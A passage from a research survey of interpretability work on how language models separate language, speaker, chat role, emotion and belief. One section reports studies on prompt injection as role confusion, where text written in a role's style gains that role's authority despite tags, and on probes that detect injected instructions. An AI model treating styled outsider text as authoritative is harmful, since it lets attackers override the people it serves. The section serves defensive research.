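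### What language leaves behind

A model with a shared space for meaning can still represent which language a text is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) averaged the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, over each of 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Spanish, Portuguese and French. They then compared each sentence with the average for each language. At least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language in the first, middle and last layers alike.

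Martins and Dunn present this as a challenge to the idea that middle layers are neutral between languages. It rules out the strong version of that idea, in which those layers discard the language, but it isn't evidence against the model representing language and content separately. If the model adds the same French term to the content of every French sentence, French sentences will cluster together, as they did. For the same reason, a probe that could identify the speaker at every layer would not show that the model mixes speaker and content together.

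Some of the test sentences were correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). Human readers could not assign these sentences to either language, but the model's representations of them began to drift towards Spanish from about the fourth of its 16 layers. A model may likewise assume a default speaker when a text gives no clue to its author.

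Other findings are harder to reconcile with clean separation. Marinov and colleagues found that the directions for different pairs of languages were mostly close to perpendicular under their adjusted measure, but overlapped where the languages were related. Adding a language direction changed the odds of the next word but gave only limited control over the text the model then wrote. Some speakers are probably also more closely related than others, since a physicist and a chemist have more in common than either has with a pirate.

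The languages a model learns in training can affect how it represents meaning, as can the language of the prompt. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models that differ in the second language they learned alongside English. The same English concept could shift towards opposite ends of a contrast in meaning depending on that second language, even after the researchers aligned the models' representations.

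Models also differ in how much they share concepts across languages. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports that GPT-2 shows almost no sharing between English and Mandarin beyond what unrelated sentences would show, while multilingual Llama and Qwen models show more. This is unsurprising because GPT-2 learned mainly from English, but it means that shared concepts depend on training and are not common to all language models.

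### Taking the voice out of speech

Speech models offer a second comparison, in which "speaker" means a person's voice. A recording carries both the words and the voice, and engineers often want only the words, either to convert one voice into another or to protect someone's privacy. ContentVec, a model from 2022, was designed to represent speech without the voice. *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability* (Li, Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that it cut the accuracy of speaker identification from 73.7% to 37.7%, a large reduction but far from complete removal. Li, Zhu and Li developed a filter that adds noise to the parts of a representation on which a speaker classifier relies most. In a different speech model, the filter reduced their measure of leftover speaker information from 18.8% to zero, while errors in the recognised words rose only from 2.11% to 2.30%.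 But that measure depends on how one classifier divides its attention between inputs, so a score of zero does not prove that no trace of the voice remains.

Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, used a tougher test. They trained a generator to recreate speech from each representation alone, then checked whether a speaker-verification system could match the result to the original voice. The system's error rate was 16% for ContentVec, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the voice had been preserved. The error rate rose to about 47% for a representation trained to predict the written text and limited to 256 codes, although word errors also rose, from ContentVec's 0.6% to 2.7%. Either the text training or the limit on codes alone left plenty of the voice in. Ordinary language models have neither pressure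 to drop the speaker, and they need to keep track of who is speaking. Separation in a language model would therefore have to mean storing both speaker and content so that each can be changed independently, rather than discarding one.

### Where speakers differ from languages

Most sentences keep their content when translated, but a change of speaker sometimes requires a different answer. A model that answers "eight" when asked in English how many planets there are should answer "huit" when asked in French. But if the model is playing a scholar of 1500, it should answer "seven", because astronomers then counted the Sun and the Moon as planets and left out the Earth.

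This weakens the analogy less than it might seem to. A model translates by combining a concept with a language to choose a word, and it answers in character by combining a question with a speaker to choose an answer. The Chinese word for "book" then corresponds to the scholar's answer about the planets, and the concept of a book corresponds to the question. A model could represent the proposition that there are eight planets the same way whether the Assistant affirms it or the scholar denies it. The representation of the proposition should therefore stay the same when the speaker changes, even if the speaker's verdict on it does not.

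Other differences may make speakers harder to separate. Nearly every word shows which language it belongs to, but the only sign of the speaker may be a tag or description hundreds of words earlier that the model has to keep track of. Training data also contain many translations, in which the content stays fixed while the language changes, but far less text in which many different speakers make the same statement. EuroLLM's translations improved, especially for its less common languages, after its developers added text aligned across many languages in the last tenth of training. Körner and colleagues suspect that this text caused the improvement. But they also obtained supporting results with OLMo-2, a model trained on English that picked up other languages by accident, so deliberately adding aligned text may not be essential.

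### A matching experiment for speakers

The experiment of Dumas and colleagues could be copied almost step by step. It needs two speakers and two questions, with a different answer for every combination. "True" and "false" would not do, because the same word could come from either speaker on either question. The scholar and the Assistant provide a suitable example:

| | What do the planets circle? | How many planets are there? |
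|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | the Sun | eight |
| The scholar of 1500 | the Earth | seven |

The source prompt would describe the scholar and ask for the number of planets. The target prompt would describe the Assistant and ask what the planets circle. Researchers would copy the activation of the last token before the answer from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. The answer "the Sun" would mean that the copying had changed nothing, and "seven" would mean that it had replaced both the speaker and the question. "The Earth" would mean that it had replaced only the speaker, making this answer the counterpart of "lemon" in Italian. If no layer produced "the Earth", the model might still represent the speaker and the question separately but compute them at the same depth, as some of the newer models seem to do with language and concept.

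Next, they would copy only the activations of the question. If those activations represent the question independently of the speaker, the answer should become "eight", which is the Assistant's answer to the scholar's question. The description of the speaker has to come before the question in the prompt, because the question's activations depend only on earlier words. If the description came afterward, the activations would contain nothing about the speaker and would pass the test whether or not the model separates the speaker from the question.

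The decisive step would again be to average activations. Researchers would put the same question to a dozen other characters, average the question's activations across them, and insert the result into the Assistant's prompt and the scholar's. If the model represents the question independently of the speaker, the Assistant should still answer "eight" and the scholar "seven". If it instead stores something like "the planets as a medieval astronomer sees them", the average should produce confused answers. Researchers should leave both target speakers out of the average, as Körner and colleagues did with languages. Averaging over different wordings for a single character would show whether any benefit comes from mixing speakers. Questions that every character answers the same way, such as 7 × 8, would show whether changing the speaker harms the model's answers more generally.

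A search of research papers in December 2026 found no published experiment of this kind, though one search could easily have missed one. The search found two studies that patch a speaker's identity while keeping the question the same.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told small models to answer exam questions as personas that differed by one word, such as a "good student" and a "bad student". They picked questions that one persona got right and the other got wrong, and copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. Early layers processed the persona word, and attention in the middle layers carried its effect to the answer. This shows a route by which the speaker can influence an answer, but both runs contained the same question, so the study could not test whether the model's representations of the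 speaker and the question can change independently. The effects were also tiny. Personas with negative descriptions lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.0027.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with demographic groups in Mistral-7B. Inside the model, groups with similar views in American opinion surveys tended to lie closer together. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their total error. Patching one layer's attention at the identity word had a statistically reliable effect for only one of six types of group, those defined by race and political ideology. If a model gives nearly the same answer for every speaker, patching can change almost nothing, even if the model represents the speakers clearly. This is a good reason to begin with speakers as different as the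 scholar and the Assistant, and to check that the model gives all four answers correctly before copying anything.

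## Probes for roles: does the model track whose text it is reading?

The user and the Assistant are the obvious speakers to try the readout test on, because a chat model deals with them more than any others. But in ordinary chats, the tag, the wording and the subject all change together at every turn. Users mostly ask and the Assistant mostly answers, so a probe trained on real chats could score well by detecting questions.

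### Training a probe on tags alone

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this problem by putting the same text in every role. For each model, they took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and put a copy of each inside the tags for the system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning roles. Many recent models use the reasoning role to work through a problem before they reply. At each layer, Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the role from a single token's activation. They excluded the tags' own activations, so the probe had to rely on any effect the tags had on the activations of the text inside them.

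Every passage appears once in each role, so the passage gives no clue to the label. If *r* is the role and *x* is the passage, then

$$P(r \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{5} \quad \text{for every } x$$

and a classifier that had only the words would be right 20% of the time, however powerful it was. Position could also have given the role away, because in many models the reply comes after a block of reasoning and so sits further along the sequence. Ye and colleagues put filler of random length in that block and matching filler in front of the other copies.

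For each token, the probe gives five probabilities that add up to 100%. A token's "reasoning score" is the probability it gives the reasoning role, and the other scores are defined the same way.

### A conversation about tomatoes

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A beginner asks how to grow tomatoes, then whether to grow them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. Before each reply, the model reasons in a clipped style ("Must keep it a few sentences, maybe bullet points"). The researchers ran the conversation with its correct tags, with no tags, and inside a single pair of user tags, as if the user had typed all of it. The table gives the average score at the middle layer for the role each piece of text originally had.

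| Original role | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The first column shows that the probe works on conversations, although its training data contained none. The other two columns are surprising because the probe was trained to detect tags. Its scores barely change when there are no tags, and when everything is wrapped in user tags, the reasoning still gets a user score of only 2%.

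A single chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with four models and 200 conversations. People had written the user messages, and each model wrote its own replies. This time the false tags were tool tags, which normally mark a program's output. The first two columns of figures are user scores, and the last two are assistant scores.

| Model | User messages, user tags | User messages, tool tags | Replies, assistant tags | Replies, tool tags |
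|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The tags did not determine the scores, since both tool-tag columns would then be close to zero. The tool score of the mislabelled text stayed below 20%, and the pattern was similar from early to late layers.

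### One signal or two?

Ye and colleagues conclude that style and role tags both affect a single internal signal for role, and that the signal follows style when the two conflict. The model can therefore treat text written in a role's style as having that role's authority.

Reasoning about how to answer a question differs from the answer in content as well as style. In a further test on gpt-oss-20b that helps separate the two, another model reworded passages written in the style of reasoning, keeping the argument but not the style. The passages' average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%, so wording alone has a large effect.

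Position also affects the scores, at least for the system role, whose messages normally come first. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the very start got system scores near 100%, while the tagged system message got about 5%.

These results don't establish that the tag and the style produce a single signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reasoning tag shifts the activations by (1, 0) and a reasoning style shifts them by (3, 4). A probe trained on text where only the tag varies may read just the first number, so the style would add three times as much to its score as the tag. But a probe that subtracts three quarters of the second number from the first would get 1 from the tag and 0 from the style. Researchers could then read the tag separately from the style, which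 the original probe could not do. Ye and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote that describes the two signals as the same "up to overlapping linear projections". Researchers could settle the question by training a probe on text in which style and tag vary independently, such as questions, answers and reasoning that each appear in all five roles.

The tags also have more effect than is apparent from the percentages. For user messages in gpt-oss-20b, a drop from 99.7% to 87.6% cuts the odds from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. These are averages, so the drop could reflect a modest change in most tokens or a complete change in about one in eight. In gpt-oss-120b the odds hardly change. These results roughly fit Li and colleagues' equation, in which the tag adds a small offset *u* to a much larger content term *c*. But *c* itself seems to point partly along *u*. If so, erasing the role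 direction would also remove some of the style, and the model would fail the erasure test as the geometry in section two predicts.

On a more charitable reading, the probes may have found something like the inferred author in Andreas's toy encyclopedia, with the tag as one clue among several. A conversation inside tool tags is what a model would receive if a program returned a saved chat. The tool returns the text, but the user's words still come from a user, just as the textbook's sentence about the Sun still comes from the textbook when the Assistant quotes it. A model that keeps track of writers should therefore produce high user scores here. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise followed the current speaker, whether or not that speaker was the Assistant. This reading fits the untagged conversations well, but it does not explain the system message that scored 5%, since both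 its tag and its wording pointed to the right source.

### Does the signal predict behaviour?

Ye and colleagues also assembled 160 test cases from prompts by Geng and colleagues (2025), each with a system message and a user message that gave conflicting instructions. They used the ratio of system score to user score, measured before gpt-oss-20b replied, to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's. This prediction had an AUROC of 0.74, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. A prediction based on the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.59. The role scores evidently correlate with what the model does, but this doesn't show that they cause it.

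In October, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reused the method on two newer models, using the system score to distinguish documents with an outsider's instructions from similar documents without them.

| Documents compared with ordinary ones | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| All documents with instructions | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Those whose instructions the model followed | 0.822 | 0.802 |
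| Those whose instructions it did not follow | 0.631 | 0.757 |

These AUROCs are respectable, but an attention-based method reached 0.949 and 0.887 on the documents whose instructions the models followed. The role score also did better on those documents, which suggests that it reflects how the model treats the text as well as what the text contains. But Gupta and Tembey describe their version as an exploratory adaptation, and they did not repeat the test of style against tag. The result of that test comes from four models with at most about 120 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

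### Can a model recognise its own words?

A network's activations depend only on the tokens it receives. If a developer inserts exactly the tokens that the model would have chosen, every activation is the same as if the model had chosen them. The model can therefore only infer that a text is its own, based on how closely the text resembles what it would have written.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such an inference in how confidently models predict the next token. They measured this by entropy,

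$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Since this was true of all five, it cannot be explained by one model writing unusually predictable prose.

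The gap was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at around 70 billion. It was also absent in pretrained networks. Public versions of OLMo-3 32B from each stage of training show when it appears. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, the gap existed only in assistant turns. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between replies, it also appeared in user turns and in text without tags. So here too the model came to rely less on the tag and more on the text.

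The models seem to recognise partly the persona and partly the network's own habits. When all five models played a pirate, each still had the lowest entropy on its own pirate's text, so a shared persona does not remove the difference between networks. But when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote as one of eight personas and then processed the text as another, its entropy was higher than when the two matched. Its entropy was lowest when it wrote and processed the text as the default Assistant.

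None of this requires the model to represent an author. Asvin G. and Lindsey found directions that track how unexpected the latest token was, and steering towards "unexpected" raised the entropy of the next prediction. A model's own text contains few tokens that it considered unlikely, so the entropy of its predictions could stay low for that reason alone. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite stronger evidence for an explicit representation from Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), who found a "self" direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that can be used to make the model either claim or deny having written a text. The text's predictability explained the model's claims of authorship poorly.

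### Words put in the Assistant's mouth

A second kind of experiment inserts words that the model would probably not have chosen. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

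Lindsey next added a direction for "bread" to the activations of the original sentence. The model became more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. A direction for an unrelated word worked less well, and adding the "bread" direction after the forced answer did not have a similar effect. Lindsey concludes that the model refers back to what it was representing before the answer. The added direction may instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread. The model could still copy the sentence accurately, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. Lindsey also stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

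Asvin G. and Lindsey traced a similar judgement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, started its reply with "Haggis is", and then asked it whether someone had inserted the opening. For five subjects where the model reliably detected insertions, it gave "yes" a probability of 56% to 99%. The researchers then replaced the stored activations of the question with those of a more specific one, "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 1% for four subjects and to 16% for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own food, replacing the stored question with the haggis one could also make it report an insertion that had never happened, and equivalent replacements worked for all eight subjects tested.

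The switch worked even after the reply was complete, so the model seems to compare the question with the reply only when someone asks. This comparison is separate from the entropy effect, because the part of the switch along the directions for entropy and unexpected tokens changed nothing and the remainder had the full effect.

In both experiments, however, a model could succeed without any record of who wrote the answer. It could instead check whether the question would normally get that answer, and a forced "bread" is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a related objection to studies that tamper with a model's activations and test whether the model can detect the change. In their tests, models could not reliably tell such tampering from changes to the input, which suggests that they detect that something is unusual without detecting where it came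 from.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reproduced concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, and that researchers at the leading companies now have to show that their models differ from open ones. This bears on Lindsey's result, which relies on injected concepts in a closed model. The haggis experiment is more reliable because other researchers can repeat it on an open model, but it uses only eight pairs of prompts and the question of fit remains.

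### What accuracy leaves out

Even a perfect role probe would not show how much of an activation the speaker accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with wav2vec2, a speech model, where "speaker" again means a voice. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher figure doesn't show that the voice contributes more to the representation, because the two accuracies come from different tasks with no common scale, and a probe can read a weak signal easily if nothing interferes with it.

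To put features on a common scale, and to separate correlated ones, Shen and colleagues reverse the procedure. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activations from a list of known features, then leaves one feature out and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. Applied to role tags, the contribution of the tag would be

$$\Delta_{\text{tag}} = U(\text{style, topic}) - U(\text{tag, style, topic})$$

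where *U* is the share of the variation in the activations that the listed features fail to predict. The same calculation for style would give a figure on the same scale.

This calculation could go badly wrong on ordinary chats. If the style always reveals the tag, leaving out either one doesn't reduce how much the probe explains, because the other makes up for it. Both contributions then come out near zero, even if style and tag together explain a great deal. Ye and colleagues' mislabelled conversations would work much better, because they break the link between style and tag. Shen and colleagues note that an encoding probe, like an ordinary one, is still observational, so researchers would also have to intervene on the tag's share of the activations.

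## Whose emotion and whose belief: states assigned to speakers

A chat model that reads an angry message and writes a calm reply has to keep the two moods apart. It could learn separate directions for the user's anger and the Assistant's, but it would then need more for every character in every novel. It would need fewer directions if it had a single representation of anger and some way to mark whose it is. Beliefs raise the same problem, since a scholar from 1500 and the Assistant disagree about whether the Sun orbits the Earth. Experiments on emotions and beliefs suggest that models mostly use something like shared representations, and that they often mark the owner by position in the text rather than by identity.

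### How to make an emotion vector

To study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

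The researchers averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token so that the emotion would already be apparent. They mostly used a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average for all emotions from the average for that emotion's stories. They then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary most, since these had little to do with emotion.

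*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues) extracted emotion vectors from two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, as it did in Claude. The method therefore works outside Claude, but this result concerns how emotions relate to each other, not how a model assigns them to speakers.

An active emotion vector does not always represent the speaker's emotion. In one prompt from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user feels great after taking Tylenol for pain. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers during the user's own message. The user is not terrified, so the vector seems to reflect the danger of the situation.

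### Two speakers with different emotions

To separate the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, and assigned each speaker an emotion at random. An excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. They chose the emotions at random because speakers' moods tend to go together in real conversations. They then labelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" and computed four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn they measured.

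| | Measured on the Human's turns | Measured on the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were highly similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles, even when they came from the same turns. The model therefore represents "the person speaking is sad" in much the same way whoever is speaking, and uses a different direction for "the other person is sad".

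The right angle alone is weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The similarities among emotions within each set are more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how similar each emotion was to every other emotion in the same set, and the patterns in the two sets closely matched. The model seems to represent the same relationships among emotions in both sets, but along different directions.

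Neither map is specific to the Assistant. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story the Assistant was telling.

A simple sum would produce these results. If *s* is speaking to *t*, and they feel emotions *e<sub>s</sub>* and *e<sub>t</sub>*, the activation would be roughly

$$h \approx u_s + p(e_s) + o(e_t)$$

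Here *p* gives the present-speaker vector for an emotion, *o* gives the other-speaker vector, and *u<sub>s</sub>* is what all of *s*'s turns share. Since *p*(sad) is nearly the same for the Human and the Assistant, sadness adds nearly the same vector whichever of them is speaking. This is close to what the additivity test requires, with an emotion in place of a statement.

However, these vectors would not show a fixed direction for the Assistant (*u<sub>s</sub>*), like the offset in Li and colleagues' equation, even if the model had one. Every Assistant turn would contain it, so subtracting the average over all emotions would remove it. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out representations specific to the Assistant. Averaging over the other person's emotions could also hide an interaction, for example if the model represented anger at a frightened person differently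 from anger at a smug one.

### Representing someone else's anger

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered with the vectors while Claude answered the message "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker vector for fear, the reply began "Hi. I don't know what to do." With the other-speaker vector for fear, Claude tried to reassure someone: "Hello. You're safe." The other-speaker vector for anger produced an apology. These replies suggest that the model uses the distinction between speakers, but others were much less coherent. For example, the other-speaker vector for surprise made Claude introduce itself as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership.

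The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain part of the present speaker's reaction. The present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker vector for anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of about 0.33 to 0.36 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Those closest to the vector for fear included "valiant" and "vigilant". The result for happiness is harder to explain, since "disgusted" and "horrified" were among the closest matches. Claude wrote the dialogues, so some of these similarities may come from how it tends to write conversations.

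If the links are real, erasing the user's anger from an activation would also remove part of the Assistant's apology, which would limit how precisely anyone could edit the model.

### Emotions that the model looks up when it needs them

Just before a reply, the model processes the colon after the word "Assistant". Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors there for eight prompts in which the user's mood should differ from the Assistant's, such as one where the user cheerfully plans to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. The readings at the colon correlated with the average readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The sample is small, and the result is unsurprising because the network predicts the first word of the reply from the activation at the colon. But it shows the model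 moving from the user's emotion to the Assistant's before the Assistant has written anything.

The same retrieval happens within a narrative. In 16 scenarios, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people. When "her" referred to a friend who was calm, the "calm" vector was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had linked each emotion to the right person and retrieved it when the text mentioned that person again.

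Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a lasting state that represents a character's emotion at every token, even during small talk. They wrote dialogues that began by describing a character's emotion. The character then expressed it, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. A classifier picked the emotion from 15 options, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39%, when the topic was neutral, to 83%, when the character discussed other people.

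The classifier worked on new dialogues like those it was trained on but failed on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and even those activated it very weakly. It had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a lasting state, if there is one, may be nonlinear, or may exist only as information in earlier tokens that the model can recall. Unlike a person, who has to carry sadness forward after receiving terrible news, a language model can consult the original sentence again at every word.

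### The current character and the previous one

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a similar division in Qwen3-32B, using traits instead of emotions. They prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight people. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. Their probe contained several classifiers, which they call *slots*, and learned which slot to use for each person at each point in the text.

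The probe identified traits 30% of the time with one slot and 47% with two, averaged over all the people described so far. One of the two slots specialised in the person the text was describing, and the other in the person before. So if Bob's description follows Alice's, the activations during Bob's description contain both people's traits, mostly along different directions.

The same slots appeared when the user and the Assistant took turns describing people, and neither slot was tied to the user or to the Assistant. There was also no detectable difference between how the model represented traits in self-descriptions, such as "I wake at dawn without alarms", and how it represented a stranger's traits. These results agree with the emotion results on the main point. But the internal structures of the two slots were only weakly related (r = 0.34), so the slot for the previous person is not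 simply a copy of the other one along new directions. Traits therefore provide weaker evidence than emotions that a model can reuse content unchanged.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested whether the model uses the information that the probe can decode. Suppose the text describes Alice as tall and then Bob as cool. When the model was asked whether anyone was tall, patching the activations of Alice's sentence changed the answer, but patching those of Bob's sentence had almost no effect, even though a probe can decode Alice's trait there. The model did use the copy of Alice's trait in Bob's sentence to identify who came after Alice and to detect when neighbouring people had opposite traits.

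The limited use of this second slot may explain why Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on a recall test. The model read "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" and a matching sentence about drinks, then had to recall who did what with each. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded, so newer models may have better ways of keeping information about two people separate.

### What Noor believes about the milk

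A belief is more complicated than an emotion because it attaches a proposition to a person, and the proposition may be false. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, although that is now false in the story.

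Zhu and colleagues trained probes on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether the character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues describe the story's facts as the model's own belief, but these facts could just be what an omniscient reader would know.

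Steering gave a clue to how the model uses this information. Mistral correctly answered 33% of questions about a character with a false belief. Adding a direction for the character's belief alone did not help, with accuracy at 30%. Adding a direction for "the character believes this, but it is false", which marks the disagreement between the character and the facts, raised accuracy to 66% but lowered it from 95% to 85% for characters with true beliefs.

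According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that models represent the omniscient view fairly stably, but that their representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

### How a model finds the right belief

To answer a question about Noor, a model has to connect the person, the object and the belief. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model gives matching labels to things that belong together, and that these labels are separate from the things themselves. If Alice and Paris both have label 1 while Bob and Rome have label 2, the model can find Alice's city by looking for the city with label 1.

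*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses labels of this kind. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees the other. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model should answer "coffee". A second story puts Carla's sentence first and changes the drinks, so the correct answer becomes "tea".

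The researchers copied the activation of the last token before the answer from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then the activation contained the answer itself. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activation must have represented something like "the first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first.

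Prakash and colleagues call this process a *lookback*. As the model reads, it labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance, and stores the labels of the character and the object alongside each drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the position of the right drink, then looks back again to fetch the word. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, another lookback lets the model use Carla's actions to work out what Bob believes.

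Order is an unusually good label when there are only two characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that in nine models it works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models depend more on other cues, such as the words themselves. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how models update a link when the situation changes and found that the details vary between model families. Llama models carry the link mainly in the vectors that attention heads search through, while in Gemma models it also shows clearly in the vectors the heads search with.

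### Changing whose view the model gives

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) came close to running the swap test on beliefs. The researchers gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then searched for small groups of directions that controlled the models' answers.

At the colour word, some directions stored the colour without determining whose view it belonged to. Directions chosen for their control over the answer about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% as much control over the answer about reality. At the end of the question, other directions determined which of the two views the model gave. Copying the part of an activation along these directions from a text about someone's belief that a different object had a different colour made the model answer with Anna's colour in every case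 where it would normally give the real one. It never gave the colour from the other text, so the edit had changed whose view the model gave without bringing in new content.

OLMo-2-7B also needs these directions in normal operation. Removing them cut its accuracy on beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the corresponding directions for reality cut its accuracy on reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

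A researcher using only a probe could have drawn the wrong conclusion. In one model, a probe on the colour word identified with 100% accuracy whether the colour was believed or real, but the directions that controlled the answer did not contain that information. The tests cover only simple sentences and models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models answered accurately enough on only one of five sets of sentences.

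In a companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han extended the idea to paintings, films, memories, hypothetical situations and reported speech. Directions that controlled which view the model used in one kind of context also had substantial control in others. The model may represent "Anna believes the cup is blue" in a similar way to "In the painting, the cup is blue". But these experiments used models with about three billion parameters, and models of that size could not infer beliefs reliably in the first study.

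Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, reached a similar conclusion with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Some of its attention heads track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, both for false beliefs and for outdated photographs, which involve nobody's perspective. This fits the steering results of Zhu and colleagues, where the improvement came from marking the disagreement. A model may be able to keep Anna's belief apart from the facts without a special representation of Anna as a person.

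Models still confuse what someone believes with what is true. *Mechanist* (2026) gives an example in which a model is told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model may then answer Los Angeles when asked where the final is, and New Jersey when asked where James believes it is. Such errors occurred in GPT, Gemini and Claude models as well as open ones. They may occur because James's belief contradicts a fact the model learned in training, whereas the colour of Anna's cup is arbitrary. The scholar's belief about the Sun would also contradict a learned fact.

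### A relation rather than an identity

In these experiments, the model attaches reusable content (an emotion, a colour or a drink) to one of several relations: the present speaker, the other speaker, the first character, or what someone believes as opposed to what is real. Such relations refer to different people in different contexts, as "I" and "you" do, whereas a representation of the Assistant's identity would refer to the Assistant in every turn.

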